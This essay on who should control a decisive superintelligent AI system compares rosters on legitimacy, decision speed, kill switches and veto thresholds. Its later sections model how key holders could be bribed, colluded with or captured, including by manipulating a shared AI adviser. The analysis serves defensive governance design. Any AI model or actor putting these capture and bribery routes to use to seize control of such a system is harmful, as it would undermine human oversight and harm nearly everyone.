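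If only the consent of democracies counts, tyrants have no veto, and all nine of MacAskill's founders are democracies. But consent means little when refusing is ruinous. Buchanan and Keohane's example is the World Trade Organization, which weak democracies have little choice but to join. A small democracy would have even less choice if a coalition close to superintelligence offered it good standing. The nine governments also can't consent for Indians or Brazilians, who didn't elect them. Most of the world's people live in autocracies, so they have no elected government to consent for them.

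### A say for everyone affected

The all-affected principle holds that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. In *The All-Affected Principle* (2024), Fung and Gray trace it to a maxim in the Roman emperor Justinian's law code that what touches everyone needs everyone's approval. They illustrate it with a novel in which a billionaire in Texas cools the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere. The climate improves in some countries and worsens in others, but people outside the United States have no democratic way to stop him.

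In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the philosopher Robert Goodin identified a serious difficulty with the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a vote on it, because who is affected depends on what the voters decide. Suppose a board is deciding who should vote on releasing a model's weights. Releasing them would affect everyone, but keeping them secret might affect hardly anyone outside the project, so the board can't list the voters until it knows the result.

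Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. But someone also has to choose which questions come to a vote, and almost everyone has an interest in that choice. The principle would then mean "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere". *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that this is the only coherent reading of the principle but makes it useless for its original purpose of drawing boundaries between electorates.

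This objection has little force against a worldwide vote on a decisive AI system, which could affect everyone, though it is a good objection to letting the whole world vote on a town's parking charges. The rival all-subjected principle, which gives a say only to people under an authority's coercive power, produces the same electorate, because the system's controllers could coerce anyone.

Deciding how much influence each person should have is harder. Everyone could have an equal say, or a say in proportion to what they stand to gain or lose. *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy* notes that the proportional version fits best with a view of democracy as a way of adding up interests. If a training run might kill everyone, the stakes are roughly equal. If the system might be used against one country, its people have far more at stake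 than anyone else, and proportional influence might give them something close to a veto. But someone would have to measure the stakes, which would give them a lot of power.

Since a world electorate that votes on everything is impossible, Goodin settles for international law that would compensate people harmed by decisions made elsewhere. This would work badly for a decisive system, because nobody could force its controllers to pay.

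### A standard for global institutions

Buchanan and Keohane don't require global democracy either, because the world has no shared political community or institutions to support it. They ask instead whether an institution:

- has the continuing consent of democracies that respect their citizens' rights
- avoids persistent violations of basic human rights
- provides benefits that people couldn't get without it, with no much better alternative within reach
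- follows its own procedures and pursues its stated goals
- gives outsiders the information to judge it, and a way to challenge its goals and the choice of whom it answers to

They allow some flexibility on the middle three, since an institution might deserve support despite a failing if the alternatives were bad enough. The table compares the rosters on this standard and the two simpler ones.

| Roster | Consent of states | A say for everyone affected | Buchanan and Keohane's standard |
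|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power club | Members only, unless others sign | No. The US and China have 21% of the world's people, and the five permanent members 25% | Weak, unless many democracies also consent |
| Allied democracies | Members only, unless others sign | No. The nine founders have 9% | Better, but most democracies are outside |
| All states | Yes, if all sign | Partly. Governments vote, and many are unelected | Wide consent, but little benefit if the leading states stay out |
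| Developer consortium | None, unless states authorise it | No. Shareholders at most | Weak on consent and openness |
| Citizens | Only if states sign a founding treaty | Closest. A referendum gives everyone a vote, and a lottery gives everyone a chance of one | Good on openness, but democracies would have to consent |

Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds information to a used-car dealer who won't let a mechanic examine the car, which gives buyers reason to assume the worst. A roster would have to keep a decisive system's weights secret, but it could still publish its votes, its reasons and the system's specification.

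A bigger problem is that Buchanan and Keohane wrote their standard for bodies like the World Trade Organization, which attempt far less than a government does and generally can't use force. *The Elusive Basis of Legitimacy in Global Governance* (2004) suggests that many international organisations won acceptance because their narrow mandates made them look more like bureaucracies than states. A treaty that only halted AI development might have a narrow enough mandate, but a body that directed a decisive system would not. Outsiders' criticism usually works because institutions need their cooperation, which the controllers of a decisive system could do without. The outsiders would probably need a key of their own to have the influence Buchanan and Keohane want for them.

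### Letting the results decide

Some people would say that none of this matters much if the roster makes good decisions. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave a careful version of this view in 1986. He argued, roughly, that an authority is justified if following its instructions helps people act on the reasons they already have better than deciding for themselves would. A patient following a doctor's instructions might be an example.

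Any roster could pass this test. If a halt by two powers prevented human extinction, it would have served everyone well, including the billions of people who had no say in it. Developers would have a strong claim on technical questions, which they understand best.

Every candidate can predict good results from its own rule, but nobody can check the prediction until afterwards, when a release of weights or a seizure of power may be impossible to reverse. A benevolent dictator would also qualify on expected results, and might later stop being benevolent. Expected results make a much better case for brief emergency powers, like the thirty-day limits on training in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, because other people can soon review those powers.

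### Counting people in orders of magnitude

Forethought defends a coalition of democracies on different grounds. Going from a single ruler to a system that represents a hundred million people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, or eight orders of magnitude. Going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion multiplies it by only about ten, or one order of magnitude, so the first step matters far more.

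This measures people on a logarithmic scale, and the result depends almost entirely on that choice. The base-10 logarithm of the nine founders' 760 million people is 8.9, and that of the world's population is 9.9. The coalition therefore gets 90 percent of the way from one ruler to all of humanity, compared with 9 percent by a simple headcount.

A footnote in Forethought's *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, another version of the same note, gives moral diversity as the aim. A wider range of moral views allows compromise and makes it more likely that at least some of the people in charge are thoughtful.

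If the benefit of adding people comes from including more moral views, it levels off even faster than a logarithm. Suppose 1 percent of the world's people hold some moral view. The chance that a random group of *n* people includes none of them is 0.99ⁿ, which is 90 percent for 10 people, 37 percent for 100 and 0.004 percent for 1,000. Adding hundreds of millions more people barely changes the chance that someone in the group holds the view.

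By this test, a global jury of 1,000 would do about as well as the whole world, and probably better than the coalition, whose citizens are far from a random sample of humanity. For example, none of the nine countries has a Muslim or Hindu majority, although Muslims and Hindus make up about 40 percent of people.

The logarithmic scale also implies that replacing a dictator with a junta of ten generals is as great an improvement as extending representation from a tenth of humanity to everyone, because both are tenfold increases. Hardly anyone would accept this. Democracy is better than dictatorship mainly because people can remove their rulers, and the number of people a ruler claims to represent doesn't capture that.

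The scale also doesn't fit complaints about fairness. An Indian without a say has the same complaint whether the roster represents one other person or 760 million. For someone who cares about that complaint, the second step is larger because it would give a say to about 7.4 billion more people.

The argument supports the weaker conclusion that avoiding a single ruler should come first. Forethought's case for stopping at a coalition is more convincing when it rests on feasibility. If a campaign for global democracy led the United States to build the system alone, the result could be the autocracy everyone wanted to avoid.

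### Who wants a strong leader

Forethought also worries that global democracy might make authoritarian rule more likely. Its evidence is the 24-country survey, in which support for rule by a strong leader or the military was 64 percent overall but 31 percent in the coalition's likely members.

The survey is from 2023, and Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024) gives a median of 31 percent across 24 countries, ranging from 8 percent in Sweden to 85 percent in India. The figures differ because a median counts each country once, while Forethought appears to have weighted countries by population. India has about 42 percent of the 24 countries' people, so its high figure greatly raises the weighted average. If that average is 64 percent, the weighted average for the other 23 countries is about 49 percent.

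The weighted figure is the relevant one for a world referendum or global lottery. The median is a better guide for a body with one vote per state, and it is much less alarming.

Neither figure shows that people want to abolish democracy. Pew Research Center's *Representative Democracy Remains a Popular Ideal* (2024) reports that 79 percent of Indians also called representative democracy a good system, so nearly two thirds must have approved of both. When Pew asked people how to improve their democracy, no more than about 1 percent in any country suggested replacing it with something undemocratic. The questions were about people's own countries, and someone who wants a strong leader at home may fear a foreign one who controls a decisive AI system. Still, the gap between the likely members and the rest is large enough to justify protecting basic rights from a simple majority of the world's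 voters.

### Those who cannot vote

Every roster leaves out most of those it would affect. If births continue at about 130 million a year, more people will be born in the next 63 years than are alive today. A roster's decisions would also affect animals and perhaps digital minds (software with experiences or interests of its own), though nobody knows whether such minds are possible.

Forethought argues in the coalition's favour that neither a coalition nor a global democracy would represent most beings with moral status, so including all living people may gain little. This seems wrong, because failing to consult people who don't exist yet doesn't justify ignoring living people who can be consulted. The exclusion could also pass to the next generation, since only about 5 percent of the world's births are in the nine founding countries.

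A trustee could speak for those who can't vote. Since 2016, Wales has had a commissioner for future generations who can review what public bodies do and make recommendations but can't block a decision. A trustee with a key to stop could veto irreversible acts, such as releasing the weights. But those represented couldn't dismiss a bad trustee, and animals couldn't complain about one. For future people, it may be better to leave decisions open than to appoint someone to guess what they would want. Forethought proposes an interim arrangement that members would have to renegotiate after a fixed number of years, partly because AI could by then help them design a better one.

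Digital minds might also need protection from the roster's members. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn warn in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018) that countries competing for business might weaken rules against mistreating digital workers, since strict rules would put them at a disadvantage. A single authority could prevent this competition, but its members might profit from the same workers, so a trustee for digital minds would have to be independent of those members.

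### Voters who can be copied

Giving digital minds a vote would create another problem. Forethought points out that after AGI, a country could increase its population very quickly by creating digital citizens or by using artificial wombs and robots to raise the children. Under one person, one vote, the country that grew fastest could take over.

Suppose a country of 10 million people starts creating digital citizens, and its population doubles every month. After ten months it has 10.2 billion citizens, more than the rest of the world combined. Computers might copy a digital mind much faster than that. A global lottery would have the same weakness, because the new citizens would fill most of the jury.

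Forethought would therefore fix each country's share of the votes in advance. This removes the incentive to increase a population to gain votes, but it becomes unfair if populations change for ordinary reasons. If one country's population grew tenfold while another's stayed the same, each citizen of the first would have a tenth of their former influence. A commenter on Forethought's note also objected that a faction could multiply inside a democracy, win its elections and capture the country's fixed share of the world's votes. So each country would need its own rule to prevent this. All copies of a person could share that person's original vote, for example, though copies that had lived separately for years might reasonably object.

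### Whom people trust

A roster with a good claim to decide will still struggle if few people accept that claim. In a survey summarised by Forethought, people who work at international organisations saw such organisations as more legitimate when membership was regional rather than global, when groups other than states could take part, and when diplomats deliberated. They also thought that requiring consensus made organisations worse at solving problems. These results are mildly encouraging for a small coalition that includes citizens' groups, but insiders may accept arrangements that the public would not.

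The public doesn't much trust either of the leading AI powers. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 37 percent trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 27 percent trusted China, compared with 53 percent for the European Union and 55 percent for people's own country. People may trust companies even less. In a 2023 American poll commissioned by a group that favours regulation, 82 percent didn't trust technology executives to regulate AI. These polls asked about regulating AI in general, and people might answer differently about a system that could dominate the world.

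People can trust their own country to regulate AI and still feel that their politicians don't represent them. In Pew Research Center's 2023 survey, a median of 74 percent thought elected officials didn't care what people like them think. A median of 70 percent liked the idea of citizens voting directly on major national issues, and 58 percent liked the idea of experts making decisions instead of elected officials. Many people might therefore welcome a public vote on whether anyone may build a decisive system and be content to leave much of its operation to experts.

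## How fast each roster could act or stop

People may accept a roster's right to decide and still find it useless because it decides too slowly. *The Costs of Decision-Making* (Buchanan and Tullock, 1962), a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, sets out the standard analysis. James Buchanan (an economist, not the philosopher who wrote with Keohane) and Gordon Tullock weigh two costs of any voting rule. Decision costs are the time and effort members spend reaching agreement. External costs, or exploitation costs, are the harm members suffer when others outvote them. Requiring more members to agree raises decision costs and lowers exploitation costs, and the best threshold minimizes their sum.

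The time and effort needed to reach a decision rise steeply near unanimity. If everyone must agree, each member can block the deal and so has a reason to hold out for a larger share of the gains. If four out of five are enough, the others can go ahead without a stubborn member. In some towns, a fifth of nearby property owners can block an exception to the zoning rules. Persuading 80 percent of the neighbours is hard, but much easier than persuading all of them.

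Eric Posner and Alan Sykes apply this trade-off to international bodies, and think the hard part is designing a rule that is both efficient and fair to members. They suggest quadratic voting, in which members buy votes and the total price rises with the square of the number bought. Ten votes cost 100 times as much as one, so members save their votes for what matters most to them. Posner and Sykes concede that the idea may be too unusual to adopt soon. On an AI roster it would also favour rich states, unless every holder got the same budget.

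Governments that fear exploitation can also insist on a right to leave. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans found that, among organisations created between 1945 and 2014, exit clauses were more common under majority or weighted voting than under unanimity. Leaving would offer little protection against a decisive AI system, because its controllers could coerce former members as easily as current ones. Governments would therefore probably demand vetoes, which would slow the roster down.

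### Choosing a threshold

Suppose each key holder independently approves 95 percent of sound proposals. If all must agree, five holders pass 77 percent of these proposals, 15 holders pass 46 percent, and 193 pass about 0.005 percent. Requiring only four of five holders to agree raises the five-holder figure to 98 percent.

A looser rule also passes more proposals that exploit someone. The table assumes that each of the five holders approves 30 percent of those:

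| Approvals needed | Sound proposals blocked | Exploitative proposals passed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 16.3% |
| 4 of 5 | 2.3% | 3.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.2% |

If sound and exploitative proposals are equally common, and passing an exploitative one is as bad as blocking a sound one, four out of five is the best rule. Once passing an exploitative one is more than about seven times as bad, unanimity is better. This is a reason to require unanimity, or close to it, for releasing the weights, and a lower threshold for decisions that the holders can reverse.

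Buchanan and Tullock argue that members bargain less hard over small steps because they gain less by holding out. A roster could therefore approve a training run in stages, but each stage adds another chance of refusal. If a run needs ten approvals and each of five holders independently votes yes 95 percent of the time, the run will finish about 8 percent of the time when the vote must be unanimous and about 80 percent of the time when four votes are enough.

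### Holders who follow, oppose or pay one another

Real holders influence one another, which matters most in a large group. Suppose all 193 governments follow the same adviser on half of all proposals and judge the rest independently. If the adviser, like each government, approves 95 percent of sound proposals, all 193 would approve a sound proposal about 48 percent of the time instead of almost never. But they would also share the adviser's mistakes.

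Rivalry has the opposite effect. If one of five holders accepts only half of sound proposals because it distrusts whatever the others want, a unanimity rule passes 41 percent of sound proposals, while a four-out-of-five rule passes 90 percent.

Trading votes can break a deadlock. Suppose one holder gains 10 from a proposal and another loses 3, while a second proposal does the reverse. Each holder would veto the proposal that harms it, but passing both leaves each 7 better off. If two holders can outvote a third, they may make the third bear the losses from their deal.

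Tying decisions together can also let a dispute over one hold up the others. The UN Security Council appoints the chairs of its sanctions committees and working groups as a single package. In 2026 China and Russia refused to recognise the committee on Iran, and by August none of these bodies had a chair, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). This was the longest gap since at least 1979.

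### Vetoes in the Security Council

The UN Security Council's five permanent members had cast 320 vetoes by 7 April 2026, excluding two in private meetings, according to *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026). The Soviet Union and Russia cast 156, the United States 94, Britain 30, China 22 and France 18. Britain and France have cast none since 1990, so giving a state a veto does not necessarily cause much delay.

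Relations between the veto holders matter more than the voting rule. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) counts 30 drafts blocked by vetoes between 1990 and 2014, or 1.2 a year, and 37 between 2015 and 2024, or 3.7 a year, under the same voting rule. Some of these vetoes may have done good, since a veto lets each power stop the others from overreaching and so may prevent a war between them.

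The UN Security Council acted quickly on one part of the war that began with American and Israeli strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026, and was blocked on another. On 11 March it condemned Iran's retaliation against other countries in the region and demanded that it stop. On 7 April China and Russia vetoed a draft that encouraged countries to work together to protect shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, though 11 of the 15 members voted for it. China and Russia argued that others could read the draft as permission to use force without clear limits. The Council evidently found it easier to condemn a country than to approve anything resembling force, and it would have to do the latter to use a decisive AI system against a rival.

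Even the quick decision took 11 days. If an AI system's capability doubled every month, it would grow by nearly 30 percent in that time.

The number of vetoes also understates the deadlock, because sponsors often drop drafts they expect to be vetoed. A draft on clearing mines from the strait had 138 co-sponsors but never came to a vote, since China and Russia would probably have blocked it. The Council passed 44 resolutions in 2025, the fewest since 1991.

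### The IMF and NATO in a hurry

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, gives larger economies more votes but rarely holds a formal vote. *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations* (Payton, 2010) explains that the IMF's rules instead require the chair to judge "a sense of the meeting". Members still bargain with the official voting rule in mind. If they can see who would win a vote, the losing side has little reason to prolong the argument.

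In May 2010 the IMF's board approved a €30 billion loan to Greece a week after IMF staff and the Greek government settled the terms. Changing members' voting shares is much slower, because it takes 85 percent of the votes and the United States, with more than 15 percent, can block it. The board of governors approved a set of changes in December 2010, but they took effect only in January 2016, after the US Congress agreed.

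NATO decides by consensus. It can still act quickly when its members agree, as it did when it invoked its mutual defence clause the day after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In March 2011 they disagreed about Libya. France wanted to keep political control of the air campaign outside NATO, and Turkey responded by blocking NATO's planning. French, British and American forces started bombing on 19 March anyway, but NATO didn't agree to take over the whole operation until 27 March.

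The three countries could go ahead without NATO because they had their own aircraft. Shared keys to a decisive AI system would be meant to prevent some holders from acting without the others, so a deadlock would be harder to escape.

### Evidence from many organisations

Payton and Daniel Blake collected the voting rules of 266 international organisations. According to *Decision-making in international organizations* (Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues, 2021), about 44 percent use majority voting, 35 percent unanimity and 18 percent weighted voting. Forethought notes that small organisations and those concerned with security are more likely to require unanimity, and that it makes no significant difference how democratic the founders were. A great-power club or an allied coalition would be both small and concerned with security, so its members would probably want vetoes even if they were all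 democracies.

Sommerer and colleagues tracked the decisions of 30 organisations from 1980 to 2011 and found that moving towards majority voting led to more decisions in the long run. For example, the European Union extended majority voting in 2009, and its output rose by about 120 decisions between 2010 and 2011. The result is not statistically significant in every version of their analysis, and the number of decisions is a poor guide to how an organisation handles an emergency. But the result is consistent with the opinion of the officials who rated consensus rules as worse for solving problems.

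### One switch or two

A roster that is slow to act can still stop a system quickly if any one key holder can stop it alone. Suppose each of nine holders independently has a 50 percent chance of noticing a real danger in time. If one key is enough to stop the system, someone will stop it 99.8 percent of the time.

However, when one key is enough to stop the system, a single holder can also stop it needlessly. If each holder has a 2 percent chance per month of doing so through error, spite or greed, the chance of a needless halt is 17 percent each month and 89 percent over a year. Requiring two keys cuts the monthly chance to 1.3 percent, and the holders would still stop 98 percent of real dangers. Requiring the second key would reduce safety more if only one holder had seen the evidence and needed hours to convince another.

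A holder who can stop the system alone can also blackmail the rest, especially while a rival project is catching up. If stopping it took two keys, the blackmailer would need an accomplice. The rules could instead let any holder call a halt that lapsed after a week unless others extended it, and limit how often one holder could do this.

### What happens if nobody agrees

A deadlock can stop an activity whose authority needs renewal. In October 2026 Russia vetoed an American draft that would have closed the UN peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara the following April. A Russian draft to extend the mission for a year then received only three of the nine votes it needed, according to Lederer (2026), in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*. Both drafts would have kept the mission going for at least six more months, but neither passed, so its mandate ran out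 the next day.

If a roster had to keep renewing permission to run an AI system, any deadlock would shut the system down. That would help if the system itself were the danger, but it would leave the holders exposed if they needed the system to defend themselves against someone else's.

Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, a complaint that Iran had broken the deal would bring back UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could veto their return. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025. China and Russia disputed the result, and in September 2026 they vetoed a panel of experts on the sanctions, as Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) reports. An AI treaty could make a halt automatic in a similar way, but the key holders could still refuse to staff the body that checked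 it.

### Comparing the rosters

The table gives rough expectations for each roster, assuming that its keys work:

| Roster | Acting | Stopping |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China | Days if they agree, otherwise never | Either can refuse a new run, but halting a running system takes a switch that works in the other's data centres |
| Five permanent members | Days or weeks, with three more possible vetoes | Much the same, with more holders who could call a halt |
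| Nine allied founders | Almost as fast as Washington alone | Minutes, if each founder has a kill switch |
| All states | About a week for a vote, longer if it binds them | Slow, unless a smaller body has the switch |
| Developer consortium | Hours or days | Hours for a company's own system, longer for a competitor's |
| Citizens | Weeks for a jury, months for a referendum | Slow for a running system, but nothing new starts without their consent |

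The allied coalition is fast because three of its eight partners can object without blocking a proposal. Suppose again that each founder approves 95 percent of sound proposals. If we count only the founders' votes, one each, a sound proposal that needs the United States and any five partners also passes about 95 percent of the time. The partners therefore add almost no delay unless four or more object at once.

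A body of all states can act faster than its size suggests. On 25 February 2022, Russia vetoed a Security Council draft resolution condemning its invasion of Ukraine. The General Assembly then met in emergency session and condemned the invasion on 2 March, by 141 votes to five. But that resolution was not binding, and governments would bargain much harder over an order they had to obey.

A standing jury would need time to learn about the question. The Global Assembly's 68 hours of meetings would fill about nine eight-hour days. Jurors could prepare for foreseeable decisions, but probably not for an unexpected attack.

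### Giving emergency powers to a few people

Every roster could act faster by letting a director or small committee handle emergencies. Buchanan and Tullock point out that group decisions take the least effort when one person makes them, but that no rational member would agree to this for important decisions if that person might harm them.

Evidence on delegation is mixed. Panke, Polat and Hohlstein (2022), in *Who performs better?*, surveyed opinion on 49 international organisations and found that those with autonomous secretariats seemed better at solving problems. But Sommerer and colleagues found that delegating more authority was associated with lower output, perhaps because governments spent time monitoring the officials they had empowered. They also checked whether officials had taken over decisions that governments used to make, but this didn't seem to explain the lower output. Neither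 study measured speed in a crisis.

An executive that can only stop the system is less dangerous than one that can also use it. A World Trade Organization rule could strengthen such an executive. Under that rule, a ruling in a trade dispute takes effect unless every member, including the winner, rejects it. An AI director's order to halt the system could similarly stand unless, say, two thirds of the holders overruled it. This would prevent a single government from vetoing the halt, but not from blocking the director's appointment. The United States has blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals court, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019.

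Emergency powers can also expire, as emergency changes to training limits do after 30 days in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. Whether 30 days is short depends on how fast AI is improving. In that time, a system would become twice as capable if its capability doubled every month, and almost 20 times as capable if it doubled every week.

The executive may also dispute whether the deadline applies. American law requires a president to end military hostilities within 60 days, or 90 in some cases, unless Congress authorises them. When the Libya campaign passed 60 days in 2011, the Obama administration argued that the remaining American operations did not count as hostilities and continued them. To prevent this with an AI system, the holders could make the director's key expire on a fixed date, so that continuing would require their consent.

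## How easily the holders could collude or be captured

An emergency director who can use the system alone is an easy target, because a conspirator needs to win over only one person. Every roster faces some version of this danger. The key holders might collude, or one actor, perhaps someone without a key, might capture the roster by bribing, threatening or deceiving enough of the holders.

### The chance that enough holders are corrupt

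Suppose each of *n* holders is corrupt with probability *q*, independently of the others, and *k* of them must agree before the operators may use the system. The chance that exactly *i* holders are corrupt is C(*n*, *i*) × *q*ⁱ × (1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to pick *i* holders out of *n*. Summing this from *i* = *k* to *n* gives the chance that corrupt holders can authorize the system's use on their own.

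If *q* is 10 percent and three of five holders must agree, the chance is 0.81 percent for exactly three corrupt holders, 0.045 percent for four and 0.001 percent for five, or about 0.9 percent in total. The table compares this with two stricter rules:

| Approvals needed | Corrupt holders can use the system | Corrupt holders can block its use |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |
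| 8 of 15 | 0.003% | 0.003% |

Requiring all five keys makes a seizure very unlikely, but it lets a single corrupt holder block the system until the others meet its demands. Adding holders reduces both risks if most candidates are honest. If each holder instead had a 60 percent chance of being corrupt, corrupt holders would have a majority in a group of five 68 percent of the time and in a group of fifteen 79 percent of the time.

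### When one cause corrupts many holders

These figures are reassuring only if holders fail independently. In 2011 one tsunami disabled nearly all the emergency generators at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, so having many of them gave little protection. Key holders could likewise fail together if they belonged to the same alliance, depended on the same investor or took advice from the same AI.

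Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that a single event corrupts every holder at once, and that each holder's overall chance of being corrupt is still 10 percent. The chance that corrupt holders can use the system rises to 2.5 percent when three of five must agree, and to 2 percent under both other rules. The unanimous roster's risk is then about 2,000 times the figure in the table. Raising the threshold or adding holders cannot bring the risk below 2 percent, so founders may gain more from removing a shared weakness than from adding keys.

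The holders could easily come to rely on the same AI adviser, because each has a good reason to consult the best one available. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises work by Kleinberg and Raghavan showing that a shared scoring rule can look best to each person who adopts it and still leave society worse off, because everyone then makes the same mistakes. Anyone who secretly manipulated a shared adviser could influence all the holders' votes.

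Using AI advisers from different companies may help holders less than they expect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 yes-or-no questions. The correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Overlapping training data and similar training methods may explain this.

However, any group of forecasters would show some of that correlation, because when something unlikely happens, everyone who thought it unlikely errs in the same direction. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) found that conclusions about whether models agree too much can change drastically depending on the baseline a researcher chooses. Honest forecasting errors are also different from corruption. The correlation is still a good reason not to count three advisers from three companies as three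 independent opinions.

### Power as distinct from votes

A conspirator also has to choose which holders to win over, and the number of votes each one has can be a misleading guide. If three holders have 49, 49 and 2 votes, and a decision needs 51, any two of them can carry it, so the holder with 2 votes is as powerful as either of the others.

*A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, a 1954 paper by Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik, proposes a way to measure each member's voting power. In its model, members join a proposal one by one in a random order, and the member who gives the proposal enough support to pass is pivotal. A member's Shapley–Shubik index is the share of all possible orders in which that member is pivotal, so the indices add up to 1.

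The UN Security Council now has five permanent members and ten elected ones. A proposal needs nine votes, and (for this calculation) every permanent member must be among them. An elected member is pivotal only if it stands ninth in line with all five permanent members ahead of it:

- The chance of standing ninth out of 15 is 1/15.
- The permanent members can occupy C(14, 5) = 2,002 sets of places among the other 14. In C(8, 5) = 56 of these, all five are in the first eight places.
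- Each elected member's index is therefore 1/15 × 56/2,002, or about 0.0019.
- The ten elected members have about 0.019 between them. The permanent members share the remaining 0.981, which gives each of them about 0.196.

A permanent member has about 105 times the power of an elected one, although each has one vote. A conspirator who wanted to pass a resolution would need all five permanent members but only four of the ten elected ones, so if one elected member asked for too much, the conspirator could turn to another.

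The index treats every order as equally likely, but governments have allies and rivals. *Power and Satisfaction in the United Nations Security Council* (O'Neill, 1996) adjusted the index for likely alliances, based on how countries voted in the General Assembly. By this measure, veto holders with outlying positions, such as China, had especially high power, and members without vetoes had almost none. A conspirator would probably find it hardest to win over the holder who agreed least with the others.

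Someone who only wants to block the Council, perhaps to prevent it from halting a dangerous project, needs just one permanent member. Gould and Rablen (2017) assessed the structural changes in 11 proposals for reforming the Council. The only change that reliably improved both fairness and efficiency by their measures was requiring two negative votes for a veto. If a decisive AI system were governed this way, it would be harder for one captured government to block a halt, but easier to misuse the system, because conspirators would need only four of the five permanent members.

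The same method applies to an allied coalition. If a decision needed only the United States and any five of its eight partners, the United States would have an index of 0.44 and each partner about 0.07. A conspirator would have to win over the United States but would not need any particular partner.

### How little a bribe might cost

In theory, someone can bribe a committee for almost nothing. In *Bribing Voters*, Dal Bó (2004) imagines three neighbours who jointly own a green space. A developer wants to buy it for a very low price and cover it with houses. All three would hate this, and the sale needs two votes. The developer promises each neighbour a penny for voting yes, plus full compensation if that neighbour's vote is decisive.

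Each neighbour then does better by voting yes, whatever the others do. If the other two agree with each other, the neighbour's vote doesn't change the result, and voting yes earns a penny. If they disagree, the compensation covers the loss. All three therefore vote yes, and because no single vote is decisive, the developer gets the land for three pennies in bribes.

Dal Bó proves that this works for a committee of any size and any majority short of unanimity. But he assumes that the briber can see how people vote, that voters care only about the outcome and the money, and that they can't make binding deals with one another. The voters also have to believe the briber will pay them. That would be difficult with a decisive AI system, because nobody could force whoever gained control of it to pay. A conspirator would probably have to pay in advance.

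Bribery can be cheap even without such a complicated promise. In *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024) consider a three-member committee where two votes pass a proposal. If it passes, each member loses an amount between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely and known only to that member. A briber who pays two members must offer each 1 to be sure of both votes, at a total cost of 2.

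Bribing all three members costs less than half as much as bribing two. If each of the other two members accepts with probability *v*, the chance that exactly one of them does is 2*v*(1 − *v*). A member who would lose *v* therefore expects to lose 2*v*²(1 − *v*) by voting yes. This loss is highest when *v* is 2/3, where it equals 8/27, so a bribe slightly above 8/27 persuades everyone, for a total of about 0.89. Each member accepts less because the third bribe makes any one vote less likely to decide the outcome.

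Enlarging the committee and raising the voting threshold in proportion makes it more expensive to bribe, but the cost grows more slowly than the committee's size. A unanimity rule makes bribery most expensive. In the three-member example, it would raise the price to 3, because every vote would be decisive.

### What governments have paid for votes

The UN Security Council offers some evidence of vote-buying. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) found that American aid to a developing country rose by 59 percent when the country joined the Council, and UN aid by 8 percent. The UN increase seems to come from UNICEF, over which the United States has long had great influence.

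Aid to a poor country jumped in the year it won a seat on the UN Security Council and returned to its old level almost as soon as the two-year term ended. This suggests that donors were paying for influence, since they are unlikely to have noticed a country's needs because of its seat and then forgotten them that quickly. The increase was also larger in years with major diplomatic events. Donors may have used threats as well as payments, since the United States cut aid to Yemen after it refused to vote for the use of force against Iraq.

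*Bilateral or Multilateral?* (Dreher, Lang and colleagues, 2021) compares the money that elected members of the UN Security Council received with their votes on 2,530 decisions from 1946 to 2015. Members received more only when they voted with the United States. The United States gave aid directly to friendly governments and used its influence over the IMF and World Bank to reward less friendly ones, because American voters find it harder to trace money that goes through an international body. American aid to Tanzania rose from $38 million to $116 million when it joined the Council. When Bangladesh was a member in 1979, its American aid fell, but the IMF's loan commitments to it rose from zero to $85 million.

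These studies don't show how many votes the money changed, because a donor may reward a government that would have agreed anyway. The evidence is also mostly about Western donors. *Strategies of a Rising Power* (2025) notes that research on whether China does the same has been inconclusive.

Governments with less than 0.2 percent of the power can still be worth paying, because a resolution needs some of their votes and extra votes make it look more legitimate. Dreher and colleagues cite an estimate that unanimous approval by the Council raises American public support for using force by 6 to 10 percentage points. Conspirators on an AI roster might similarly pay for more keys than they needed, to make it look as if the world supported their seizure of power.

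A rich conspirator could afford to bribe a body of all states. Paying $1 billion each to 129 governments, two thirds of the UN's members, would cost $129 billion, about an eighth of what an international AGI project might spend on development. Many governments would refuse at any price, but the conspirator could choose which ones to ask.

### Where each roster is weakest

In a club of great powers, the main danger is a bargain that benefits all the members. Each leader could faithfully serve their own country and still agree to divide the rest of the world into spheres of influence. Mutual hostility would not necessarily prevent this. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union were bitter enemies when they secretly divided eastern Europe in August 1939. Their deal lasted less than two years, but holders of a decisive AI system could do permanent harm in that time.

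It may also take little to buy a permanent member's consent on an issue it cares little about. In November 1990, when the Security Council authorised force against Iraq, China abstained, which does not count as a veto. Immediately after the vote, the US administration unblocked a $140 million World Bank loan to China, according to a US congressman quoted by Dreher and colleagues. China would surely demand far more to let someone misuse a decisive AI system, and it might prefer a share of control to money.

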